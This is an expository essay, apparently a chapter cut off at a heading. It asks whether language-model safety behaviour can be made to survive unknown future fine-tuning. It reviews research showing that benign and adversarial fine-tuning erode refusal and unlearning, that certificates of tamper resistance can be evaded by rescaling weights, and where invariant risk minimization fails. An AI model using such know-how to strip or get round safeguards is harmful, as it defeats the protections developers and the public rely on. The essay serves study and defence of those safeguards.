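# Can safety properties be made invariant to unknown future fine-tuning?

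## What it would mean for safety behaviour to survive fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is the further training of a trained machine-learning model on new data. A developer trains a large language model on a very large body of text, then trains it more briefly to answer questions and refuse dangerous requests. The developer then lets other people use the model, and many of them train it further for their own purposes. Each round of fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, so it can also change the safety behaviour, even if nobody intends it to. The developer cannot know in advance what the later rounds will be. One proposal is to train the model so that its safety behaviour stays fixed across a few fine-tuning tasks, in the hope that it will stay fixed across the rest. The idea comes from causal statistics, where there is some reason to expect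 a rule that is optimal in several different sources of data at once to hold in a new one. How reasonable that hope is depends a good deal on what counts as staying fixed and which tasks "the rest" includes.

The mechanics are simple. The training data are usually pairs of a request and a desired answer. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write the aim as finding a change Δθ to the weights θ that minimises

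Σ −log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ),

where uᵢ is a request, sᵢ the standing instructions that precede it and aᵢ the answer wanted. The training algorithm takes a small batch of pairs, works out which way each weight should move to make those answers more probable, moves the weights a little that way (one "step"), and repeats. The sum runs over the new data only. If the data are arithmetic problems, no term in it concerns what the model does when someone asks for help with a pathogen, and that behaviour ends up wherever the new weights happen to put it.

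People fine-tune other people's models because few can afford to build their own, and because the result often works better than the alternatives. Meta's guide to Llama 2, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), recommends fine-tuning for custom products. OpenAI keeps its weights private but sells fine-tuning as a service. Qi and colleagues note that fine-tuning takes less computation at each use than writing longer instructions into every prompt, and often gives better and more stable results. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) describes fine-tuning open-weight models as the main way for practitioners short of expertise, computing power and specialised data to use AI.

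### Refusing and not knowing

Refusal training makes a model safer by rewarding it for declining harmful requests until it does so reliably. This changes the model's behaviour but leaves the harmful knowledge in its weights, where a carefully built prompt (a "jailbreak") can still get it out. Unlearning is further training meant to remove a chosen body of knowledge and keep the rest. *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the general recipe as a forget loss, computed on the text to forget, plus γ times a retain loss, computed on ordinary text. Two forget losses are standard. RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) pushes the model's internal activations on the text to forget towards random vectors, and NPO (negative preference optimization) treats that text as examples of answers to avoid.

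Unlearning is appealing because a jailbreak can't extract knowledge that a model no longer has. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test of unlearning with several thousand four-option questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. The questions cover precursors, neighbours and components of dangerous knowledge, because a public test of the dangerous facts themselves would spread them. An early version of the unlearning method RMU lowered the score of Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight chat model, from 65.5% to 29.3% on the biology questions, where guessing would give 25%. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, fell by only 1.5 points. Li and colleagues also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activations, to pick out the right answers. It did only slightly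 better than chance, which they took as a sign that RMU does more than hide the knowledge. They conceded that RMU does not prevent relearning in models whose weights are public.

### Six unrelated tasks

That concession turns out to be too narrow. Wang and colleagues took Zephyr-7B, unlearned it with RMU or NPO, and then fine-tuned it on six tasks that have nothing to do with biology: school mathematics, sorting news stories by topic, judging the sentiment of film reviews, inference between sentences, working out what a pronoun refers to, and spotting paraphrases. Their measure is forget quality, defined as one minus accuracy on the WMDP biology questions, so that a higher number means more forgetting. The practical top of the scale is about 0.75, the score of a model that guesses. (To score 1 a model would have to know the answers and avoid them.)

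| Zephyr-7B | Forget quality before fine-tuning | Average over six fine-tuning tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| RMU | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.47 |

RMU had raised the model's forget quality about 0.3 above that of the untreated model. During fine-tuning, that lead averaged 0.05. Each figure in the last column is the average of three readings, taken a quarter of the way through training, halfway and at the end. Unless forget quality fell below that of the untreated model, at least about half of the lead had gone by the first reading.

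The top row is the control, and most of the argument depends on it. Fine-tuning on the same six tasks taught the untreated model no biology, so it is unlikely to have taught the unlearned model any. The most likely explanation is that most of the answers were in the weights all along and RMU blocked access to them, even though the linear probe did poorly. In that case, "unlearned" describes the developer's aim, while the result for this method and this model was closer to suppression, much as with refusal.

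A customer would have had no hint of any of this. The RMU model reached 82.4% average accuracy on the new tasks and the untreated model 82.5%. Nor would a test before release have helped in choosing between methods, since RMU looked much better than NPO beforehand and somewhat worse afterwards. The size of the loss is not a constant of nature either: when Wang and colleagues applied NPO to a different model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, forget quality went from 0.73 to an average of 0.61, a much milder decline. (Their paper's main purpose is to propose a remedy, invariant LLM unlearning or ILU.)

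Refusal training had shown the same weakness earlier. In 2023 Qi and colleagues fine-tuned two chat models with a single pass over Alpaca, a common, harmless dataset of instructions with helpful answers. They gave each model 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 grade the replies from 1 to 5. The share of replies with the worst grade rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7b-Chat. A second harmless dataset, Dolly, did slightly less damage.

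Those models are old now, but the effect persists. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight newer chat models on harmless data. In 84 of the 138 resulting models, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least ten percentage points. The effect depended heavily on the data. With LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, the Alpaca dataset weakened refusal in all 21 fine-tunes of seven models, while school mathematics left refusal nearly intact in all but one model. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* therefore overstates the case for these models when it opens by saying, without qualification, that fine-tuning on maths problems breaks safety guardrails.

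Cao and colleagues also found that the weakened models still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, even though they refused less. A probe fitted on the original model, and not refitted, separated the two kinds of request almost perfectly in all 138 fine-tunes when it read the activations at the end of the request. The separation shrank only at the last position before the answer begins.

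### Four strengths of guarantee

"Safety survives fine-tuning" is not yet a claim that anyone could check, because it leaves out which fine-tuning. Let M be the released model and A an adaptation, meaning a complete recipe: the data, the optimiser, the step size, the number of steps, the weights that may move, the random seed. A(M) is the model that comes out. Let S be a safety score, such as forget quality or the share of harmful requests refused, and s the value it has to stay above. A guarantee then has the form

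for every A in C: S(A(M)) > s,

where C is the adaptation class, the set of later changes that the guarantee covers. Even the seed belongs in the recipe. In 4 of the 40 combinations of model and dataset that Cao and colleagues ran with LoRA, changing nothing but the seed decided whether refusal weakened by ten points or not.

Claims in this area come in four strengths, which papers do not always keep apart.

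- *Universal.* C contains everything that anyone could do to the weights. What *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) defines as "strong resistance" leans this way: harmfulness must stay under a threshold after any number of training steps.
- *For a bounded class.* C contains every adaptation within stated limits. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) assumes an attacker who has full access to the weights but a limited budget, for example 500 steps.
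- *On average.* Adaptations come from some probability distribution, and only the mean of S(A(M)) has to exceed s. The 0.42 for RMU is an estimate of such a mean from six tasks.
- *A floor on the cost of removal.* Any A that brings the score down to s costs at least k, in steps, computing time or money. The "weak resistance" of the Immunization paper is of this sort.

A guarantee that removing a safety behaviour takes some minimum amount of training can be equivalent to a guarantee that the behaviour survives a bounded class of adaptations. If every adaptation that uses less training than k leaves the score above s, then every adaptation that brings the score to s or below uses at least k, and vice versa. The two guarantees differ when the class is limited by something other than the amount of training, as in "any amount of training, but only on arithmetic". A guarantee about the average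 score is weaker because it can hold even when one task removes the behaviour. If a model's forget quality is 0.70 after fine-tuning on any of nine tasks but 0.36 after a tenth, the average is still 0.67, but anyone who fine-tunes on the tenth task recovers the hazardous knowledge.

The most careful definition so far of a floor on attack effort is in Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They count the updates an attack needs before its loss on the harmful data falls to a set level. A certificate is a lower bound on that number, computed from some property of the released model. It may hold for only one attack or for every attack in a stated family, and the second is a much stronger guarantee. An attacker can multiply certain weights in a transformer (the usual architecture of language models) by a constant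 and divide certain others by the same constant, which leaves every output unchanged but changes how fast gradient descent learns. A certificate that holds only for the original attack does not cover an attacker who rescales the weights first.

None of the four forms is enough on its own, since a model that outputs gibberish, and that no training can repair, satisfies them all. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* therefore adds further conditions. The protected model must still perform well on harmless tasks ("stability"), and it should learn new harmless tasks about as fast as an unprotected one ("trainability"). The protection must also hold against harmful data that the developer never had ("generalization"). Trainability is formally optional, but the paper argues for it on the grounds that people with no bad intentions will look for ways to remove a safeguard that gets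 in the way of ordinary fine-tuning.

### Why the universal form is false

A simple argument rules out the universal guarantee. Take any unprotected model M′ with the same layers and the same number of weights as M. The weights of each model are a list of numbers, and the two lists have equal length, so some change turns M's weights into those of M′. Since C contains every change, it contains this one, and S(M′) is not above s.

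Training can also produce M′, so the argument does not depend on counting the overwriting of a file as fine-tuning. Let the loss be half the squared distance between the current weights and those of M′. Each step of gradient descent with step size η (between 0 and 1) multiplies the remaining distance by 1 − η, so the weights come as close to M′ as one likes from any starting point, protected or not. Someone who has no copy of M′ can reset M to random numbers and repeat the original training without the safety stage. That is enormously expensive, but the universal guarantee has to hold for any budget. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, reach the same conclusion in practical terms: enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so the most a technique can do is make harmful fine-tuning onerous. The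 Immunization paper suggests cryptographic schemes for strong resistance, under which nobody can change the weights without authorisation, but these restrict C by controlling access rather than by making the weights themselves resistant.

The argument proves less than it may seem to, because the attacker in its counterexamples could have built M′ without the protected model. For this reason the usual threat models exclude anyone who can afford to train from scratch, and *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) also excludes those who can distil the model (train a fresh one on its outputs). The exclusion seems right. It also limits how high a cost floor can usefully be, since further resistance adds no protection once removing a safeguard costs more than getting an equally capable unprotected model some other way. It remains open which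 restrictions on C make a guarantee both true and worth having.

### Accident and attack

The most important restriction concerns the purpose of the fine-tuning. In benign adaptation, someone fine-tunes a model for an unrelated purpose and any harm to its safeguards is a side effect, while in adversarial adaptation they fine-tune it to remove the safeguards. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues distinguish a "safety regime", where the concern is accidental misuse, from a "security regime" with motivated attackers.

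Customers with ordinary tasks do not search for the most damaging recipe, so an average over realistic tasks is a useful measure for them, and a bound that holds for nearly all those tasks is better. An attacker does search, so only the worst case in C counts. On Wang and colleagues' RMU model, one pass over 60 samples of the forgotten material lowered forget quality from 0.68 to 0.36, the level of a model that had never undergone unlearning. For refusal, Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) tried up to 40 settings of each attack on 21 open-weight models in *TamperBench* and found at least one highly effective attack for each model.

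An adaptation can be malicious even when its data are harmless. Qi and colleagues pointed out that an attacker could look for the innocent dataset that happens to erode refusals most, and a filter on the content of training data would let it through. C also depends on who sets the limits. A company that sells fine-tuning as a service can limit C by restricting what customers control. In 2023, customers of OpenAI's service could choose only their data and the number of passes over it. Once the weights are public, whoever downloads them chooses the whole training procedure.

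Restricting the requirement to benign adaptation can make a guarantee possible, as with SpecDef, a method from the *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control* paper. SpecDef rescales parts of the weights so that the model's outputs stay the same but later training is provably slower, as long as nobody works against it. The same paper proves that an attacker who knows enough about the method can restore the original speed with only a linear increase in the model's size.

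## The causal theory of invariance

Statisticians who study prediction face a similar question about which restrictions on future changes make a guarantee both true and useful. They fit a rule to data from a few sources and want it to keep working on data from a source they have never seen. Each source is called an "environment", and might be a country, a period of years or a laboratory condition. Bühlmann (2018), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, distinguishes the environments in the training data from a much larger set that includes all future ones, and looks for the rule whose worst error over the larger set is smallest. That set plays the same role as the adaptation class C in a guarantee about fine-tuning. No rule does well across every conceivable environment, but causal theory describes a large set of environments across which one rule does.

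*Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (Kühne, Schur and Peters, 2026) gives the example of an insurer who predicts claims from a car's safety features and its colour. Both correlate with claims, but only the safety features affect them. A driver who adds safety features to get a lower premium also becomes less likely to file a claim. But if the driver gets the lower premium by choosing another colour, the likelihood of a claim stays the same and the insurer's prediction is wrong. The insurer can avoid this error by using a prediction rule that ignores colour.

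### Direct causes and invariance

A structural equation model writes each variable as a function of its direct causes (its "parents") and some random noise:

Xⱼ ← fⱼ(parents of Xⱼ, Nⱼ).

The arrow means that the right-hand side produces the left-hand side. An intervention replaces one or more of these equations and keeps the rest, for example by holding a variable constant or increasing its noise. Each intervention gives a new distribution over the variables, and so a new environment.

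Let Y be the variable to predict. If interventions can replace any equation except Y's, the distribution of Y given its parents (its direct causes) is the same in every environment, because it depends only on Y's equation and Y's noise. Bühlmann calls the proof trivial and traces the point to the economist Trygve Haavelmo in 1943. The result holds for the full set of parents. A prediction rule that omits a parent, or uses a cause of that parent in its place, may fail when the environment changes.

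Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, reasoned in the opposite direction, from invariance to causes. Their method, invariant causal prediction, tests, for every subset of the measured variables, whether the distribution of Y given that subset is the same in all the training environments. It returns the variables that belong to every subset that passes. If each test wrongly rejects a true hypothesis with probability at most α, the method returns only direct causes of Y with probability at least 1 − α. This holds because the set of direct causes passes its own test with at least that probability, and whenever it passes, the variables common to all passing subsets must all be direct causes.

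A method that always returned no causes would also satisfy this guarantee, and invariant causal prediction does return none when it has only one environment. Adding environments can only enlarge the set of causes it can identify. For linear models with Gaussian noise, Peters and colleagues prove that the data identify all the direct causes if, for instance, each variable other than Y has its own experiment that fixes it at a value different from its mean. In their simulations of 100 settings, the rate of false selections stayed within the intended 5%, while the error rates of competing methods reached 40% and more. Because the method is cautious, it was the best at recovering the exact set of causes in only 23 of the 100 settings.

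Finding the causes also helps with prediction, at least in the worst case. *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2015) considers a set of inputs given which Y has the same distribution in all training tasks. It proves that regression on this set has the smallest worst-case squared error over all distributions in which that relationship still holds. In the linear case, this regression's error is the variance of Y's noise, however the inputs change. No rule has a smaller worst-case error, because in some of these distributions the other variables carry no further information about Y.

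If the adversary has fewer options, a better rule may exist, because a rule can also safely use any effects of Y that no permitted intervention can reach. Kühne and colleagues call the resulting set of variables the "stable blanket" and prove that, under any fixed intervention, the predictor built on it is at least as good as the one built on the direct causes. In general, a robust rule can use more information when the future changes can be described more narrowly.

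### What the guarantee assumes

The method requires data sorted into known environments, but the analyst doesn't need to know what changed in each one. Combining several conditions into one environment makes the method less informative but not wrong. However, sorting the data by Y, or by something that Y influences, can destroy the invariance by creating differences that have nothing to do with the environment.

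Nothing may interfere with Y's own equation. Peters and colleagues think analysts can often check this. In one of their applications, biologists had deleted single genes in yeast, measured the activity of thousands of others, and knew which gene they had deleted each time. The paper also sketches a weaker test for cases where a few environments may have interfered with Y, provided the analyst can put an upper bound on how many.

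The relevant variables must be observed. An unmeasured cause that acts only on Y is harmless because it counts as part of the noise, but an unmeasured variable that influences both Y and something upstream of Y causes problems. Peters and colleagues extend the method to some of these cases, though the computation is much harder.

All of this has to hold in the new environment as well as in the old ones, and no amount of training data can show that it does. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues write that invariance across the training tasks is testable, but invariance in the future task is a strong assumption, and they believe that nothing of interest follows without one like it. In *Against All Likelihood*, Lopez-Paz (2026) similarly argues that a claim of invariance is incomplete until one specifies the changes under which the thing stays the same, and that there is no general recipe for choosing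 those changes. The claim that safety survives fine-tuning is therefore incomplete until one specifies which kinds of fine-tuning it covers.

An intervention can also push the inputs well outside the range of the training data. The direct causes still determine Y as before, but a rule estimated from that data has to extrapolate. Kühne and colleagues note that their results don't cover this case.

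### Two regressions on the same data

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, use a small example to show how ordinary training departs from the invariant rule. There are two inputs. X₁ causes Y, and Y causes X₂:

X₁ ← Gaussian(0, σ²)
Y ← X₁ + Gaussian(0, σ²)
X₂ ← Y + Gaussian(0, 1)

The numbers in brackets are means and variances. There are two training environments, one with σ² = 10 and one with σ² = 20. Least-squares regression within each gives these weights:

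| Inputs used to predict Y | Weights when σ² = 10 | Weights when σ² = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.091 and 0.909 | 0.048 and 0.952 |
| X₂ alone | 0.952 | 0.976 |
| X₁ alone | 1 | 1 |

The weights in the top row are 1/(σ² + 1) and σ²/(σ² + 1). Given X₁, Y has variance σ², and X₂ measures Y with an error of variance 1. The best estimate weights each input in proportion to its precision, so the weight on X₂ grows with σ². This weighting is optimal as long as the environment stays the same. The regression on both inputs has a mean squared error of 0.91 in the first environment and 0.95 in the second, compared with 10 and 20 for the regression on X₁ alone.

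Empirical risk minimization (ERM), the ordinary practice of minimising the average loss over pooled data, therefore uses X₂. With equal data from the two environments, it gives X₁ a weight of 0.0625 and X₂ a weight of 0.9375. If someone replaces the equation for X₂ with the constant one million, Y still lies near zero, with a standard deviation of about 4.5 or 6.3 depending on the environment, because Y does not depend on X₂. The ERM rule now predicts about 937,500, while the rule that uses X₁ alone has the same error as before. Since the constant could be any number, every rule with a nonzero weight on X₂ has an unlimited worst-case error. Changes to X₁ determine its weight in the same way. If someone sets X₁ to c, then Y is c plus noise, and a rule with weight a on X₁ and zero weight on X₂ is off by (1 − a)c on average, which stays bounded for all c only if a = 1.

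A fully rigorous argument needs a change this large, but the pooled rule can also do worse than the causal rule under a milder one. If all three equations still hold and σ² falls to 0.1, the pooled rule's error is 0.88 and the causal rule's is 0.1. The two rules have equal error when σ² is about 0.88. The pooled rule is better at all higher values, including those between the two training environments and far beyond them. Using the causal rule therefore sacrifices a good deal of accuracy in familiar conditions for protection in unfamiliar ones, and whether that is sensible depends on which changes the user expects.

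Two obvious alternatives to ERM do not find the causal rule here. The first is to minimise the worst error over the training environments instead of the average. Arjovsky and colleagues show that this amounts to ERM with different weights on the environments, and every such weighting in this example leads to heavy use of X₂. The second, invariant causal prediction, requires the noise in Y to have the same distribution in every environment. Here the variance of that noise doubles from one environment to the other, so with enough data no subset of the predictors passes the test. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore use a weaker condition, which lets interventions change the variance of Y's noise within a finite range as long as the average of Y given its direct causes stays the same.

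### Invariant risk minimization

A more basic obstacle to using these ideas in machine learning is that the raw inputs may not include the variable that has a stable relationship with the label. Suppose a network learns to tell cows from camels using photographs that mostly show cows on grass and camels on sand. It may learn to recognise grass. The label has a stable relationship with the animal's shape, but the inputs are pixels, and no subset of them corresponds to the shape. Searching through all the subsets would be infeasible anyway, because their number doubles with every added variable.

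Invariant risk minimization (IRM) therefore replaces the choice of variables with a learned representation Φ, a function that turns the raw input into features. A classifier w then turns the features into a prediction. The risk Rᵉ(f) of a rule f is its average loss in environment e. By the paper's definition, Φ elicits an invariant predictor across a set of environments if a single w, applied to Φ's features, minimizes the risk in every one of them. For squared error and cross-entropy (the usual loss for classifiers), this means that the average of Y given the features is the same in every environment where those features occur.

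In the example, the representation that keeps only X₁ meets the definition, because the best weight on it is 1 in both environments. The representation that keeps both inputs does not, since the best weights differ. A representation that throws everything away also meets it: predicting zero is then optimal everywhere. Invariance alone is thus too easy to achieve, and IRM combines it with a demand for accuracy:

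minimise over Φ and w: Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ)
subject to: w ∈ argmin over w̄ of Rᵉ(w̄∘Φ), for every training environment e.

Here w∘Φ means Φ followed by w, and the sum runs over the training environments. The problem has two levels because each constraint contains its own minimisation. Checking a single candidate Φ requires finding the best classifier on top of it in each environment, and repeating this for every candidate is impractical for a large network.

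### From the ideal to the practical version

The practical version, IRMv1, replaces the constraints with a penalty. Arjovsky and colleagues add λ · D(w, Φ, e) to the loss for each environment, where D measures how far w is from optimal in that environment and λ sets the penalty's weight. Invariance is then no longer required, because at any finite λ, training can trade a little invariance for a little more accuracy.

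The natural choice for D would be the distance between w and the best classifier for the environment, but it behaves badly. Take the representation (X₁, c·X₂) in the example, with w = (1, 0), so that the prediction uses only X₁. As c shrinks, the representation gets closer to the invariant one. The best classifier compensates for the shrinking feature by giving it a larger weight, 0.909/c when σ² is 10. At c = 0.01 that weight is already 91. The distance grows without limit as c approaches zero and then drops to zero at c = 0 exactly, so gradient descent moves away from the solution. Arjovsky and colleagues use instead the amount by which w violates the equations that define a least-squares solution:

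D = ‖E[Φ(X)Φ(X)ᵀ] w − E[Φ(X)Y]‖².

This penalty is smooth, and it is zero exactly when w is the best linear classifier. Because it only covers linear classifiers, it does not show whether some nonlinear classifier would do better in one environment than in another. The problem also remains non-convex, so the outcome can depend on where training starts.

Another difficulty is that multiplying Φ by a small number γ and dividing w by γ leaves all predictions the same but multiplies D by γ². Training could therefore make the penalty vanish without making the rule any more invariant. Fixing w in advance and letting Φ adapt to it solves this problem. In principle, this loses no generality, because any invertible change to w can be made in Φ instead.

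The last step is to fix w as a single number, 1. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that this is enough for linear rules. A linear rule with weights v is invariant for some representation exactly when v · ∇Rᵉ(v) = 0 in every environment, where ∇Rᵉ is the gradient of the risk. So Φ can be the entire predictor, and w becomes a dummy that only serves to compute a gradient. In this form the penalty works for other losses too:

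minimise over Φ: Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · ‖∇_w Rᵉ(w·Φ)‖² ], with the gradient taken at w = 1.

The gradient measures how fast the risk changes when one multiplies all the predictions by a number slightly different from 1. IRMv1 therefore tests only whether rescaling the output would lower the risk in some environment, whereas IRM tests whether any other classifier on top of the features would.

In the example that weak check is sufficient. For the rule aX₁ + bX₂, the gradient is zero when

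σ²(a² + 2ab + 2b² − a − 2b) + b² = 0.

With one environment, the solutions form an ellipse that includes the regression on both inputs. With two, the equation must hold for both σ² = 10 and σ² = 20, so the bracket and b² must both be zero. Then b = 0, and a is either 0 or 1. The rule with a = 0 always predicts zero and has twice the error of the causal rule, a = 1, so the accuracy term selects the causal rule.

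A zero penalty doesn't always mean that a predictor is invariant. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that a predictor that outputs zero for every input incurs no penalty, yet isn't invariant if the average of Y differs between environments. They expect the accuracy term to exclude this predictor, but leave open whether other non-invariant predictors can do well on both terms. Later work showed with counterexamples that they can.

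### How many environments are enough

The main positive result concerns linear models. Y depends on some hidden variables Z₁ through a fixed linear relationship plus independent noise with mean zero. Other variables Z₂ may correlate with Z₁ and with the noise in any way at all. The learner sees neither set directly, only X, a list of d numbers that mixes the two linearly in a way that still allows one to recover Z₁. Let Φ be a linear representation of rank r, meaning that it keeps r independent features of the d. The theorem holds that if Φ elicits an invariant predictor across the training environments, and these number more than

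d − r + d/r

and lie in "linear general position", then the predictor is invariant across all permitted environments, including those that nobody has observed.

General position requires the training environments to be diverse enough that, for any linear rule other than the causal one, the gradients of the risk across environments span more than d − r dimensions. If a rule on top of Φ is optimal in an environment, its risk gradient there must lie in the space of directions that Φ discards, which has only d − r dimensions. A rule that is optimal in all the training environments must therefore be the causal one, because the gradients of any other rule would span more than d − r dimensions.

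Arjovsky and colleagues also prove that general position fails only for a set of environments of measure zero, so environments with randomly chosen covariances would almost surely satisfy it. This offers limited reassurance because real environments are not random draws. For example, two random halves of one dataset have the same distribution, and splitting the data further adds no diversity. The two environments of the worked example also fail the condition, as does any number of environments that differ only in σ². These environments still identify the causal rule with the help of the accuracy term, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

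The required number of environments can be large. With 1,000 inputs and a representation that keeps a single feature, the formula gives 2,000. If an invariant representation with 500 features exists, 503 are enough. Arjovsky and colleagues call the theorem pessimistic and report that two environments often sufficed in their experiments. That is encouraging for anyone who hopes to use a handful of fine-tuning tasks as environments, but the experiments used small artificial problems.

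The paper has no such theorem for nonlinear models, which include all language models. It sketches an argument in which each environment removes one degree of freedom from the possible solutions, but its authors were "unable to phrase such a 'nonlinear general position' assumption" and prove that it almost always holds. The evidence for the nonlinear case is an experiment in which models judged whether handwritten digits in coloured images were below five. A quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so no rule based on shape could exceed 75% accuracy. Colour agreed with the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% of the time in the test. ERM reached 87.4% accuracy in training and 17.1% in the test, because it had learned to use colour. IRMv1 reached 70.8% and 66.9%.

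Later theory has filled part of the gap. *Causality Pursuit from Heterogeneous Environments via Neural Adversarial Invariance Learning* (2024) covers nonlinear relationships and shows that, if the environments are varied enough and the interventions act only on the inputs, finding the invariant set of variables amounts to finding Y's direct causes. But like invariant causal prediction, this method selects from measured variables, so it doesn't help when a network has to construct the variables itself. Lopez-Paz, who co-wrote the IRM paper, conceded in 2026 that there had been limited evidence that IRM was better than ERM. He said this was because one can learn little from a single label about the mechanism behind it, and because the two-level problem is difficult, which had led to approximations such as IRMv1.

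## Proofs and tests of where invariant risk minimization fails

Arjovsky and colleagues left open what IRM does in linear models with too few environments and in any nonlinear model. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, October 2020) answered both questions, with results mostly unfavorable to IRM.

They study a classification problem in which the label y is 1 or −1. Two groups of hidden features depend on it:

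z_c ~ Gaussian(y·μ_c, σ_c²)
z_e ~ Gaussian(y·μ_e, σ_e²)

The d_c invariant features z_c have the same relationship with the label in every environment. The d_e environmental features z_e have a mean and variance that change between environments. In the example of cows and camels, z_c might describe the animal's shape and z_e the background. The learner sees only x = f(z_c, z_e), where f mixes the features without losing information. It is also given each example's environment and unlimited data, so any failure comes from the objective and not from a shortage of examples. The goal is the "optimal invariant predictor", the best rule that uses only z_c.

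### How many environments a linear model needs

Suppose that f is linear. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that if the number of environments, E, is greater than d_e, every useful linear rule that satisfies IRM's constraint ignores the environmental features, barring coincidences among the environments. If E is d_e or less, and no environment's mean is a weighted sum of the others, there is a rule that uses environmental features, satisfies the constraint exactly and has a lower training error than the optimal invariant predictor. IRM selects the rule with the lowest training error among those that satisfy the constraint, so in this case its exact solution uses environmental features.

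The proof constructs such a rule. For Gaussian features like these, the best weight on a feature is twice its mean (when y = 1) divided by its variance. A single environmental feature usually has a different best weight in each environment, which is why one would expect IRM to reject it. But a weighted sum of several environmental features can have the same best weight in all the training environments. Let p be a list of d_e weights, scaled to length 1. The sum p·z_e has mean p·μ_e and variance σ_e², so its best weight is the same everywhere if

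p·μ_e = σ_e² · m for every training environment,

where m is some constant. These are E linear equations in d_e unknowns, and they have a solution as long as E is no larger than d_e. The new feature carries information about the label, so adding it to z_c lowers the training error.

For example, suppose two environmental features each have variance 1, with means (1, 2) in one training environment and (2, 1) in the other. The best weight on the first feature alone is 2 in one environment and 4 in the other, so it fails the test. The sum of the two features has mean 3 and variance 2 in both environments, so its best weight is 3 in both, and it passes. Predicting the label from the sign of this sum is right 98% of the time in both training environments, but only 2% of the time in a new environment with means (−1, −2). If there were a third training environment with means (3, 1), the sum would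 fail the test because its best weight there is 4, and no other combination of the two features would pass in all three.

The damage can also be large. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that a rule that uses only environmental features can satisfy the constraint and make fewer errors in training than the optimal invariant predictor. In the example, a single invariant feature with mean 1 and variance 1 would give the right label only 84% of the time.

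They tested the threshold in a simulation with three invariant and six environmental features. The invariant features allowed 71.9% accuracy, and the environmental ones allowed 99.8% as long as their correlation with the label did not change. With up to six environments, IRM generally performed about the same as ERM, and did just as badly when the correlation reversed. With seven, it came close to the optimal invariant predictor. The older formula of Arjovsky and colleagues would require ten. Even then, training often collapsed to the ERM solution unless they carefully tuned the penalty weight and learning rate.

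Seven environments are easy to find, but the threshold grows with the number of features that vary. Rosenfeld and colleagues expect complex data to have far more of these features than environments.

### Nonlinear rules that only look invariant

IRM's problems are worse with a nonlinear representation, which can treat different regions of the data differently. Theorem 6.1 of the same paper shows how to construct a predictor that has almost no penalty under the penalised form of IRM and agrees with the optimal invariant predictor on nearly all the training data, but behaves like ERM in environments far from those in training.

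The construction relies on a fact about high dimensions. If a Gaussian has many dimensions and variance 1 in each, nearly all its samples lie at a distance of about √d_e from its mean. One can therefore draw a ball around each training environment's mean, and another around its mirror image for the label −1, with a radius of √(ε·d_e) for some ε greater than 1. Together these balls contain nearly all the training data. Inside them, the representation outputs only z_c. Outside, it outputs both z_c and z_e. The classifier on top is the one that ERM would choose. The share of training data that falls outside the balls is at most

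exp(−d_e · min(ε − 1, (ε − 1)²) / 8).

With ε = 2 and 100 environmental features (d_e = 100), less than four in a million points fall outside the balls. The penalty is proportional to the square of this share, apart from a factor that grows moderately with the dimension. On those few points, the false predictor is more accurate than the true one because it uses more information, so training may well select it. The number of samples needed to tell the two apart grows exponentially with d_e.

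In the simplified version of the theorem, where all the variances are 1, the predictor fails when the new environment's mean is at least (√ε + δ)·√d_e away from every training mean and its mirror image, for some δ > 0. The predictor then matches ERM on all but a share q of the new data, where q = 2E·exp(−δ²)/(δ√π) and E is the number of training environments. For ten training environments and δ = 3, q is below 0.0005. Matching ERM need not mean a high error rate. But if ERM's classifier works reasonably well in each training environment and the new mean is a strongly reversed mixture of the training means, the predictor is wrong on more than a share 0.975 − q of the new data.

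These distances are not extreme. If the environments' means are drawn from a Gaussian, they typically lie some multiple of √d_e apart. Rosenfeld and colleagues argue that a new environment only slightly outside the usual range is already this far away.

Training on environments that cover the whole space would avoid this failure, because every new environment would be close to an old one. But IRM would then be unnecessary, because ordinary training (ERM) also does well in environments like those it has seen. In the coloured-digit problem, for example, if the training environments range evenly from perfect agreement between colour and label to perfect disagreement, colour is useless on average and ERM ignores it.

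The theorem proves that a bad solution exists, but not that gradient descent would find it. The solution is also a strange one, since the network switches its behaviour at the edge of the training data. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) point out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that the construction needs environments that barely overlap, so that the representation can memorise them. The theorem still implies that a tiny penalty and good results in the training environments can't certify a nonlinear model, such as a language model.

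### The two-bit example

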